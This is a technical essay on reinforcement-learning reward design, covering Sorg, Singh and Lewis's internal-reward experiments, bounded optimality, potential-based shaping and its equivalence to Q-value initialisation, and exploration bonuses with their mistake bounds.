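The rate depends on an output's probability as well as its reward, so a common mediocre answer can be reinforced faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 0.20, and the remaining answers have reward −1. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 17 times as fast. Once the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer is then very rare and only 0.2 above average, so learning almost stops.

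Now suppose the internal reward gives the mediocre answer −1, like the bad ones. The average reward starts at −0.98, so the mediocre answer's logit falls slightly and probability moves towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that training with R_O can take arbitrarily longer than training with the altered reward to get close to the best score, if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the designer stops training after the altered reward has succeeded but before R_O has, the altered reward has a strictly higher objective return. This is weak mitigation, and it comes from a reward that is wrong about one answer. Potential-based shaping could not produce this reward, because shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

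The theorem concerns the difference between the two training times, and its guarantee about their ratio is much weaker. If p is the initial probability of the best answer, the proof shows that training takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) with R_O and at most order p^(−1) with the altered reward. The guaranteed ratio therefore grows only as p^(−1/13), or about threefold for each millionfold drop in p, though the actual ratio may be larger. The result also assumes that the outputs share no features. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning one may help with learning the other. If their features oppose each other, the mediocre answer may keep the learner from ever reaching the best one.

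Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit, which is like the bonus for capturing the queen. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to meet two constraints in each answer. One reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise, which is R_O here, and the other gave 0.5 for each constraint met. When the model started out much better at one constraint, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit but both with R_O. In other cases with a similar imbalance, it learned both quickly with partial credit and failed with R_O. A designer therefore can't assume that partial credit will speed up learning.

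A reward can also rank every pair of outputs correctly and still teach slowly. This happens when the outputs a language model is likely to produce all get nearly the same reward, so the reward's variance across them is low. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The same reward can have high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so different models need different rewards.

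Razin and colleagues also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The accurate reward in that theorem need not be R_O, so the theorem alone does not prove weak mitigation. In their experiments, however, training on a substitute reward with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the reward used to score the model.

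### Why not improve the agent instead?

Since every gap comes from some weakness in the agent, fixing that weakness may seem more sensible than changing the reward. In the four cells, two more steps of lookahead help as much as the bonus, and the designer doesn't need to know where the food is. Bratman and colleagues themselves raise a version of this objection, that the computing time used to find a reward could go to deeper planning.

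An older idea, bounded optimality, helps to clarify the choice. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, contrasted it with perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent has the best possible mapping from observations to actions:

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

V is the expected value of the agent's behaviour in the set of environments E. This definition ignores the time it takes to work out an action. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose perfect moves, but it would lose on time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program l among those that a particular machine M can run:

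l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ 𝓛_M} V(l, M, E)

One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the second procedure, because the third is more accurate but never finishes in time.

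Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis later separated the objective reward from the internal reward in the same way. The internal reward is then one part of the program, and the best program for a given machine might pursue R_O, some other reward or no reward at all.

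The objection is therefore right in principle. A search over rewards, with the rest of the agent fixed, covers only some of the programs the machine can run, so it can't beat a search over all of them. Sorg accepts this but replies that a rich enough set of rewards can produce any behaviour, so searching over rewards need not exclude any. This reply is weakened by the fact that the machine also has to store and compute the reward. Sorg acknowledges that a designer could move all of the agent's computation into its reward function, which would save nothing.

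In practice, a better agent may need too much computation. If the line had 21 cells, a planner that checked every sequence of moves would have to examine 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 moves to find the food from the start. With the bonus, a one-step planner examines 2 moves per decision. A smarter planner that updates a table of values for the 20 cells without food 20 times needs only 800 evaluations, but this works only when there are few enough states to list, which is not the case in chess.

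It is also not always clear what would improve an agent. Looking further ahead made the undiscounted planner worse. In Acrobot, dividing angles and speeds more finely gives more precise estimates but makes the agent generalise less from each experience. Sorg and colleagues found that changing the reward in Acrobot could help more than changing this resolution.

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that in many environments a different reward still gives a strict gain after the designer has chosen the best settings the machine allows. Whether there is a gain depends on the machine. In the four cells, if the machine can run three steps of lookahead, the designer doesn't need the bonus. If it can run only two, the best planner with R_O takes 4 steps on average, and the bonus reduces this to 3.

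## What did experiments with limited agents find?

Sorg and colleagues tested their idea in five small experiments in 2010, and Sorg's thesis added a sixth in 2011. Each experiment compared the objective reward with the best internal reward found by search, using an agent with a known weakness. These agents are tiny by current standards, but their worlds are simple enough that we can see why a different reward helped.

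The first four experiments use the worm-eating bird, and its objective return is the number of worms it eats per step. The bird learns a model of its world by counting. If n(o, a) is the number of times it has taken action a after observing o, and n(o, a, o′) is the number of those times that led to observation o′, then its estimate of the probability is:

T̂(o′ | o, a) = n(o, a, o′) / n(o, a)

The bird plans with a model at every step. The model predicts that an action will do nothing in a given situation until the bird has tried it there. The final scores are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, so the speed of learning hardly affects them.

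### A short planning horizon

In the first experiment, a bird eats worms on a 3×3 grid, where three corridors lead right from a shared column. One worm lies at the far end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can always see the worm. The longest trip between meals takes six moves and a bite, and the reward arrives one step later, so a bird that plans eight steps ahead can always find a path to its next meal. With a shorter horizon, the bird often finds no reward and moves at random.

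The candidate rewards were weighted sums of eating and inverse recency. Inverse recency is the feature 1 − 1/c, which is higher for actions the bird has not taken recently. The bird updates this feature after every move but holds it fixed while it looks ahead. When no worm is within its horizon, the bird favours places and actions it has neglected, so it searches much more systematically than it would by moving at random.

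Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. The new reward helped at depths 1 to 7 but made no difference at depths 0, 8 and 9. At some depths, the bird with the new reward did at least as well as a bird that looked two steps further with R_O. With five actions, a planner that checks every sequence would have to examine 25 times as many to look two steps further.

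### Food out of sight

The second experiment uses the same grid, but the bird sees the worm only when they are in the same cell. This bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it doesn't consider which corridors it has already checked.

With R_O, the bird earned 0.0000086 per step, far less than the 0.0060 it would have earned by acting at random. In a version with lives of 10,000 steps, Singh and colleagues counted 1.09 worms per life with R_O and 60.5 with random action. In the longer runs of Sorg and colleagues, the total works out to only 1.7 worms in 200,000 steps, because the bird eats once or twice and then almost never again.

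To see why, suppose the bird finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor, on its tenth visit there. Its model now predicts a 10 percent chance of a worm on every future visit. The true chance is zero, because a new worm never appears where the last one was. Each wasted visit lowers the estimate a little, but the top corridor still has the highest estimate because the bird has found no food anywhere else. The bird therefore keeps going back there, while the new worm stays in another corridor until it is eaten. A bird that moves at random eventually enters the right corridor and finds the worm.

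The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on inverse recency. The inverse-recency weight must be large to outweigh the model's false predictions of food. With this reward the bird earned 0.0745 per step, or one worm every 13.4 steps. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not have achieved this, because it would leave the best policy in the bird's model unchanged and the bird would still be stuck.

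The unlimited agent, which remembers the corridors it has checked since its last meal, earned 0.1153. A short calculation gives almost the same figure. After eating, the agent checks the nearer of the other two corridors and then, if necessary, the last one. This takes an average of 8.5 steps from the top or bottom corridor and 9 from the middle one, or 8.67 steps per worm overall. With the new reward, the bird therefore earned about 65 percent of the best possible return. Visiting the corridors in a fixed order would take about 9 steps per worm, so the inverse-recency feature is far from a perfect substitute for memory.

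### A model that is wrong in one place

In the next two experiments, the bird can see the worm, but one part of the world breaks an assumption built into its model. In the Dark Room, the bird cannot tell two neighbouring cells apart. In Windy World, a fan blows away from the worm, so the wind's effect on the bird's movements depends on where the worm is. The model does not account for this and mixes up records of wind from different directions, so the bird tries to push past the fan when going around would be quicker.

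Sorg and colleagues wanted a reward that would steer the bird away from places where its model fails. This is harder than penalising surprises, because ordinary moves in these worlds also fail 10 percent of the time. A good model will predict the right failure rate but not which moves will fail. Their model-error feature therefore tracks whether the errors cancel out. Suppose the model gives an outcome probability p. The error δ is 1 − p if the outcome happens and −p if it does not. The bird keeps a running average ρ of these errors:

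ρ ← ρ + 0.1(δ − ρ)

If p is correct, the average error is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, so ρ stays near zero even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. In the Dark Room, the errors do not cancel. For example, a long record may lead the model to predict that the bird is equally likely to come out at the top or the bottom. If the bird then goes in at the top and comes out there ten times in a row, each exit gives an error of 0.5, and ρ rises from 0 to about 0.33. The feature is the average of ρ² over the model's three parts, which predict the bird's location, the worm's location and the bird's hunger.

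A penalty on this feature causes a problem at the start, when the bird has a bad model of everything. The candidates therefore include a third feature, a bonus based on 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the bird has tried an action in similar situations. The bonus encourages the bird to try things at first and shrinks as n grows.

For the Dark Room, the search selected weights of 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for the fading bonus. The weights for Windy World were very similar, at 0.219, −0.975 and 0.048. Sorg and colleagues tested both rewards in both worlds, along with a version with the weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05.

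| Internal reward | Return per step in the Dark Room | Return per step in Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| R_O | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy World | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Reference: best behaviour that avoids the problem area | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In each world, the reward tuned for that world closed at least 95 percent of the gap between R_O and the reference. The reference is a modest target, though, because it also goes around the problem area. Sorg expected that an unlimited agent would probably walk through the Dark Room and do better.

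The rewards worked in both worlds because they depend on the bird's own errors, not on any particular place. A penalty for entering the middle of the grid might have worked just as well in the Dark Room, but it would not have helped with a fan somewhere else.

### Swinging an arm

In their fifth experiment, Sorg and colleagues used a task they had not designed: Acrobot, the two-part swinging arm. The arm hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply force only at the joint between the two segments. The score is the number of steps the agent needs to raise the tip above the line 50 times, so slow learning worsens the score, unlike in the bird experiments.

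The objective reward is −1 for every step, so until the agent first succeeds, a good swing earns the same reward as a bad one. The candidate rewards added the height of the tip, h, which runs from −1 when the arm hangs straight down to 1 when it points straight up. The goal is at h = 0.5. The best reward found was roughly −0.1 + h at every resolution, although it gave no benefit at the coarsest one.

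This reward could be a bad choice for a stronger agent. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and the agent stops collecting it when the tip reaches 0.5. If the arm could keep its tip between those heights, an exact planner would earn more by never finishing. The planner that kept stepping back from its food in the four cells had the same problem. But the Acrobot learner was limited enough that the extra guidance helped it finish sooner.

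### Fish or worms?

Sorg's fishing experiment shows most clearly that the best reward can express different preferences from the designer's. One search covered rewards with any values for fish, worms and an empty stomach, while the other covered only shifted versions of the objective reward, which always keep the designer's ranking.

With the best unrestricted reward, the agent switched from worms to fish once its lifetime reached 26,000 steps. With the best shifted objective reward, it needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps, probably because a shift cannot remove the incentive to eat the bait. Eating a worm still gives 0.04 more reward than staying hungry, however large the constant. The unrestricted reward can penalise eating worms, so the agent learns to carry them to the water sooner. In lifetimes longer than 40,000 steps, this added about 450 units of objective return.

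Rough arithmetic shows why penalising fish served the designer in lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, even though a fish is worth 25 times as much as a worm. An agent that settles on eating worms earns about 0.04 per step, or 1,040 over 26,000 steps. A fishing agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn, so it must earn about 0.074 per step over the remaining 14,000 to match that total. In a lifetime of 20,000 steps, the worm eater would earn about 800, but the fishing agent would have only 8,000 productive steps and earn about 590 at that rate.

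### A better goal or a better start?

The comparison with shifted rewards matters because a new reward can beat R_O without expressing a different goal. *Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It used the same method as the early experiments, with a grid search over 312,130 candidates for a Q-learning agent that looks for food in a 7×7 world. The search also varied the learning and exploration rates, so the gains do not come from poor tuning of R_O's agent. Some candidates subtracted a "pain" signal, the agent's estimated probability of being in pain.

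In a world where the food moved every 1,250 steps, the agent spent an average of 1,586.5 of its 5,000 steps at the food with R_O alone, and 4,142.5 with the "chronic pain" signal added. This signal is almost exactly constant. In the chronic version, good and bad experiences are equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so they provide no information about pain and the agent's estimate stays at about 0.78. With the weights found by the search, the agent gets a reward of about 0 at the food and −0.7 everywhere else, which is R_O rescaled and shifted down.

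In a second world, where the food stayed in one place, the agent spent 1,858.6 of its 2,500 steps at the food with R_O, 2,266.3 with a shifted version of R_O, and 2,310.6 with the best reward of any kind. The shift alone provided 90 percent of the gain. This result and the fishing experiment are both examples of weak mitigation, but only the fishing experiment shows a large benefit from changing what the agent prefers.

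### Small worlds and tailored rewards

Apart from Acrobot, the early experiments take place on grids with at most a few dozen cells, although Sorg later used Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ positions. In the bird experiments, Sorg and colleagues picked a weakness in the agent, built a world where it would hurt performance, and then chose features that might compensate for it. This is a sensible way to show that different rewards can help, and to find out how. But it provides little evidence of how often they would help in problems not built for the purpose, or when the designer doesn't know the agent's weakness.

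The searches also used trial runs in the world where the agent would later be scored, and these runs did not count against its score. Sorg and colleagues found good weights by running the agent there repeatedly. A designer can do the same with an accurate simulator, but not with a robot that could break on a bad trial.

Luck in the search is unlikely to explain the large gains. In the planning-depth experiment, for example, Sorg and colleagues chose rewards using runs of 10,000 steps and then measured the chosen rewards over much longer runs. But the longer runs took place in the same world, and apart from the swap between the Dark Room and Windy World, they did not test the rewards anywhere else. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, by contrast, Metoyer (2026) fixed the tests in advance and included a task that the search had never used.

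The searches may also have missed better rewards. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, used Singh and colleagues' world of food boxes but improved a reward in small steps instead of trying every point on a grid. Over 30 simulated lives, their agent ate 13,833 times, compared with 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search. It did very well with some arrangements of the boxes but failed to learn others, so a designer who needed reliable performance might still have preferred the older reward.

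## Which internal rewards come with proofs of their own?

Most of the internal rewards in those experiments came from search, and the only evidence for them was how well they scored. Theorists worked out the effects of two other families of internal reward in advance. Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for progress without changing which policy is best. Exploration bonuses reward an agent for trying unfamiliar actions, and the bonuses that have proofs shrink as the agent learns.

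### Shaping and the best policy

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, giving it a small bonus for riding in the right direction. Sorg recounts that without a matching penalty for riding the wrong way, the program rode in circles. It could earn the bonus again on each lap without reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and identified a form that is safe. For a function Φ of the state, called a potential, each step from s to s′ earns an extra reward:

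F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that, in a Markov decision process, a policy is optimal under R_O + F if and only if it is optimal under R_O. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards along any path that starts in s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and if Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and does not change their ranking. If a run can end, the designer must set Φ to zero in the final state; otherwise a leftover term would favour some endings over others.

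The line of four cells shows the difference that the form makes. There, a bonus of 0.1 times the number of the cell entered helped a planner with one step of lookahead, but it made a three-step planner step back from the food again and again. Suppose the designer instead uses a potential of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in cells 0, 1 and 2, and 0 at the food, where the run ends. With γ = 0.99, moving right earns 0.099, 0.098 and 0.8 from the three cells, and moving left earns 0, −0.1 and −0.101. The one-step planner still goes straight to the food. In cell 2, the three-step planner values eating at once at 0.8 and the detour at:

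−0.101 + 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.99² × 0.8 ≈ 0.780

So it eats.

The theorem's guarantee applies only to agents that find an optimal policy. If the potential decreases toward the food, with 0.2 in cell 0, 0.1 in cell 1 and 0 in cell 2, the one-step planner loses 0.002 by staying in cell 0 and 0.101 by moving right. It therefore stays in cell 0 forever, whereas with R_O alone it would have wandered to the food in 7 steps on average. An exact planner would do equally well with either potential.

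Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make a suboptimal policy look optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first half of the theorem to Porteus in 1975 and mention that Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

Every potential is safe for an exact planner, but some help a limited planner more than others. The most helpful for a short-sighted planner is V*, the best achievable return from each state. If Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, then setting Φ = V* makes the expected shaped reward for a single step Q*(s, a) − V*(s). This is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so a planner with one step of lookahead acts optimally. However, computing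 V* requires solving the original problem.

Later work has tried to choose among the safe rewards. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treats invariance, which the shaping theorem guarantees, as one of three desirable properties of a reward. The other two are that the reward is easy to interpret and that it is informative, meaning that it speeds up learning. Some of the methods in the thesis use a teacher who knows the optimal policy, and one of them changes the reward as the learner's policy changes, because a reward that was informative for a beginner may do little to speed up learning later.

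### A head start for learners

For an agent that learns a table of values, shaping can be described more simply as a change to the table's starting values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. The first receives the shaping reward. The second does not, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to the estimate for every action in state s. If both agents have the same experiences, their estimates for state s always differ by exactly Φ(s).

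The proof looks at the error that each agent uses to correct an estimate. Let Q be the first agent's table. Its error is:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

If the second agent's table is Q + Φ, its error is:

r + γ max_b [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so it can be taken outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents therefore make the same correction, so the gap between their tables starts at Φ(s) and stays there.

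The agents also behave alike. Within any state, the values in the second table are higher by the same amount for every action, so the differences between actions are the same in both tables. Common rules for choosing actions, including taking the best action with an occasional random one, depend only on those differences. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to several related learning methods, and suggests that designers of table-based learners set the initial values instead of adding a shaping reward. The equivalence may not hold for learners that use a restricted representation of the state, so shaping might still offer them an added benefit.

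This result explains why shifting the objective reward by a constant changed how the fishing agent explored. Such a shift is a form of shaping, so subtracting 0.01 from every reward with γ = 0.99 has the same effect as starting every value estimate at 1.

It also means that a badly chosen potential can slow learning. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the length of the search grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates that are too high keep the growth polynomial. Shaping changes such a learner's initial estimates but not its goal, so it could not have supplied the reward that made the fishing agent prefer worms to fish.

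### Shaping for planners

A planner that looks d steps ahead stops adding before the leftover term has vanished. For a plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_d, the shaped return is:

(objective reward over d steps) + γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

Every plan starts in s₀, so the last term doesn't affect the planner's choice. The planner ranks plans by the objective reward they collect plus γᵈΦ(s_d), a value for the state where the plan stops.

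Chess programmers have used this method since Shannon described it in 1950. Their programs search a few moves ahead and then score the positions they reach, for example by counting pieces. These positions are the leaves of the search tree, so the scoring rule is called a leaf-evaluation heuristic. Sorg proves that every such heuristic corresponds to a shaping reward, and vice versa.

If limited lookahead is the planner's only weakness, shaping is all the designer needs. With Φ = V*, the score at each leaf equals the best return still available from there, so the planner chooses as well as one that searches to the end, and no other reward can do better. The argument requires a correct model and exact averages over chance events, and large problems rarely meet either condition.

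### Rewards that depend on the route

Suppose two plans lead from the same start to the same final state, one through a corridor and the other past a pit. Under R_O, neither earns anything on the way. Shaping adds the same total to both plans, whatever potential the designer picks, because they share their first and last states. But an ordinary reward can penalise the step past the pit. Sorg uses an example of this kind to prove that unrestricted rewards can express preferences over plans that no shaping reward or leaf evaluation can.

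The extra freedom helps when a planner makes mistakes in the middle of its search. UCT, a search method widely used in game-playing programs, simulates many games and scores each move by its average result. Suppose a move leads to a position with ten possible continuations, one winning and nine losing. The position is worth 1 to a good player, but UCT tries every continuation once before favouring any, so its average after ten simulations is only 0.1. With few simulations, it may drop the move too early.

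A designer could correct this by adding reward for entering the promising position, which raises the average of all ten simulations. Shaping can't do this because it adds Φ when a simulation enters the position and subtracts Φ when it leaves, leaving only a value for the position where the simulation stops.

Planners that sample chance events have a related problem. They estimate each action's value from a few random outcomes and then take the maximum, which favours lucky estimates. If two actions are both worth 0 but each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 or −1, the larger of the two averages 0.5. Such errors occur at every level of the search tree, so looking further ahead adds more of them.

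Sorg tested these ideas in Marble Maze, a 5×5 grid with eight pits. The designer earns 1 when the agent reaches the far corner, and falling into a pit sends the agent back to the start. One of the planners sampled only two outcomes for each action. A learned reward with a separate value for every transition between states led to nearly optimal behaviour at all planning depths and outperformed learned leaf evaluations at each one. Even with V* at the leaves, planning three steps ahead gave worse results than planning one step ahead, because the longer search added more sampling error than a leaf score could correct.

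The results were similar for UCT in a version of the maze without random movement, where sampling errors were gone and early bad moves were the only remaining problem. General rewards again came close to optimal behaviour at every depth, while leaf evaluations helped less at 15 steps than at 5. At a depth of 5, a learned leaf evaluation beat V*, so the best score for a leaf depends on the agent that uses it and need not be the true value of the position.

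The Othello experiment compared the two types of reward more fairly, because both had 64 adjustable weights, one for each square of the board. The shaping version rewarded the change in the weighted piece count from one position to the next. The other version rewarded the weighted count at every position, so a simulated game's total reward depended on all its positions. The agent ran 100 simulations per move and played against a UCT opponent that used R_O.

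The route-dependent reward had no advantage when both players looked 2 moves ahead. It won clearly at 16 moves, and at 32 its best result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best leaf evaluation. Sorg suggests that there was little error to correct at 2 moves and that 100 simulations were too few for either method at 32, but did not test this by adding simulations. The tie at 2 moves is consistent with the theorem, which compares leaf evaluations with all possible rewards, because the experiment used only a small family of route-dependent rewards that excluded the shaping ones.

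A designer who searches only among shaping rewards keeps the basic guarantee, since Φ = 0 gives R_O, but the best reward may lie outside that set. Marble Maze is another example of this, along with the bird with a poor memory and the policy-gradient learner.

### Planning with average beliefs

An exploration bonus changes which policy is best, at least for a while. Designers accept this because an agent that always does what currently looks best may never discover something better.

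Suppose one option pays 0.5 at every step. The other is new to the agent, which believes that it pays 1 every time with probability 0.4 and 0 every time with probability 0.6. With γ = 0.99, taking the safe option forever is worth 50. An agent that tries the new option once and then keeps whichever is better can expect:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0 + 0.99 × 50) = 69.7

An ideal planner, called Bayes-optimal, sees this because it considers how its beliefs will change after each observation. In most problems this calculation is too large to carry out, since the planner must treat every combination of a state and a possible set of beliefs as a separate situation.

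An alternative that needs little computation is to average over the beliefs and plan as if the average were the truth. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) uses this planner as its limited agent. The planner updates its beliefs after every real step but plans as if they will stay fixed. In the example, it values the new option at 0.4 per step, so it chooses the certain 0.5 and never learns more.

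Sorg and colleagues repaired this planner with a bonus for uncertainty. For an action a in state s, the bonus is:

β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_T √(Σ_{s′} σ_T²(s′ | s, a))

σ_R is the standard deviation, under the agent's beliefs, of the action's expected reward. σ_T² is the variance of the probability that the action leads to s′. Both measure ignorance, which is different from randomness in the world. An agent that knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, but it is certain that the probability of heads is one half, so the variance is zero. If the agent thinks the coin has either two heads or two tails, its average probability is also one half, but the variance is 0.25.

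For the new option in the example, σ_R is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Any β_R of 0.21 or more raises the option's value above 0.5, so the agent tries it. That try reveals the option's reward, and the bonus disappears.

### From variance to a bound on mistakes

The proof that such bonuses work in general begins with Chebyshev's inequality. For any random quantity X with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

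Pr(|X − μ| ≥ η) ≤ σ²/η²

Setting η = σ/√ρ makes the right-hand side equal to ρ. With ρ = 0.01, for example, the true expected reward lies within 10 standard deviations of the agent's average with at least 99 percent probability. The transition probabilities need one more step. Adding up the chances of error over all the possible next states shows that every one of the probabilities is within

η_T = (1/√ρ) √(Σ_{s′} σ_T²(s′ | s, a))

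of its average, again with probability at least 1 − ρ. This is the second part of the bonus, apart from its weight.

The weight must convert an error in probability into an error in value. If objective rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1−γ). With S states, errors of η_T in the transition probabilities can therefore lower the estimate of an action's value by at most γSη_T/(1−γ). Sorg and colleagues set β_R = 1/√ρ and β_T = γS/(√ρ(1−γ)) so that the bonus covers the largest error from both sources. The planner is then optimistic, meaning that its value for each state is, with high probability, at least as high as the true optimal value.

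An optimistic agent predicts a return at least as high as the optimal value and takes the action that looks best. If the return is as good as predicted, the agent is already close to optimal. If the return falls short, the agent must have visited a part of the environment that it did not know well. It learns about that part from the visit, and the bonus there shrinks. Since the agent needs only a limited number of visits to know each action in each state, it can make only a limited number of serious mistakes.

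The final theorem counts those mistakes. Let C(s, a) be the number of tries after which the bonus for an action is negligible. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent follows a policy within 4ε of the best possible return on all but about

Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1−γ)²)

steps, up to a constant and some logarithms. The bound is polynomial if C is, so the number of bad steps does not explode as the problem grows. But it leaves open when they happen. The agent might behave well for a million steps and then go wrong for a while in a corner it had not visited before. The theorem also assumes that the agent's initial beliefs are correct, in the sense that the real environment is a random draw from them.

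C depends heavily on those initial beliefs. If the agent knows that its world is deterministic, one try of each action in each state is enough. An agent without such knowledge usually starts with an independent Dirichlet prior, which in effect keeps separate counts of the outcomes of each action. For five states, two actions and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. To come within 4 of the best return with 95 percent probability, the formula requires about 6 × 10¹⁸ tries of each action in each state.

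### Bonuses that count visits

With the Dirichlet prior, the variance part of the bonus is at most 1/√(n+1), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. This is almost the same as β/√n, the bonus in an earlier paper. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) analysed that bonus without using Bayesian beliefs. Sorg concludes that Strehl and Littman's bonus also compensates for a planner that ignores its own future learning.

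*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) proposed a bonus of β/(1 + n), which shrinks much faster than β/√n. After 100 tries, it has fallen to about a hundredth of β, while β/√n is still at a tenth. The faster rate follows from how a Dirichlet belief changes. One more observation moves the predicted probabilities by a total of at most 2/(1 + n), so the benefit of another try shrinks at the same rate.

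Their agent comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but roughly |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps over which it sums reward. They give the standard bound for methods of the other type as about |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, the new bound is 1,000 times smaller.

However, the bound for the 1/√n bonus compares the agent with the best policy in the actual environment, whereas the bound for the 1/n bonus compares it with the best policy given what the agent believes. Kolter and Ng prove that an agent whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n may never find the best policy in the actual environment. In their example, one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, and the other always gives slightly less than 0.75.

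Suppose the second option always gives a reward of 0.74, and the first has averaged 0.70 over 100 tries, which takes only mild bad luck. With β = 1, the 1/n bonus raises the first option's estimate to 0.71, so the agent switches to the second and never collects the data that would correct its mistake. The 1/√n bonus would raise the estimate to 0.80, so the agent would keep testing the first option.

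Giving up on the first option may still be reasonable. The possible gain is 0.01 per step, and a Bayes-optimal agent might also decide that further tests would lose more reward than they could be expected to gain. A designer who needs good performance in every environment, not just on average, has more reason to use the slower bonus.

### Bonuses that fade

Shaping can stay in place forever without changing an exact planner's best policy, but an exploration bonus is safe in the long run only if it fades, and some bonuses don't. For example, an agent rewarded for failing to predict what happens next can keep watching coin tosses indefinitely, because no amount of experience makes them predictable.

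Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied bonuses based on information gain, or how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment. They prove that these bonuses converge to zero as the agent becomes certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards, even if outcomes remain random. A bonus that persists may pull the trained policy away from the optimal one. Caron et al. also explain that count-based bonuses can be seen as measures of information gain.

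### How large should the bonus be?

In experiments, the best weight for a bonus is usually far below the one in the theorem. Kolter and Ng tested their agent on a chain of five states, where one action gives a reward of 0.2 immediately and another gives a reward of 1 only at the far end. Their theorem sets the weight β to 2H², which is 72 for their horizon of 6, but 2.5 worked best in practice. The 1/√n bonus also worked best with a weight of 2.5, but it collected less reward than the 1/n bonus because it explored for longer.

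Sorg compared all three bonuses on a version of the chain and on Hunt the Wumpus, a game set in a 4×4 cave. The agent has one life and one arrow to kill the wumpus, a monster it can smell but not see. A breeze means there is a deadly pit in a neighbouring cell. Every agent started with the correct beliefs about how the cave is laid out, and Sorg searched for the best weight for each bonus in each task.

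| Bonus | Chain: total reward in 1,000 steps | Wumpus: average reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| 1/n | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| 1/√n | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| Variance | 3,465 | 0.508 |

The chain results are for the Dirichlet prior, under which the variance bonus behaves much like a count. The differences between the three bonuses are within the margin of error, so the advantage that Kolter and Ng found for 1/n did not reappear. In 1,000 steps, all three agents earned at least 93 percent of what the optimal policy would have earned. The environment has five states and two actions, and for that size the theorem's formula required 6 × 10¹⁸ tries of each action in each state.

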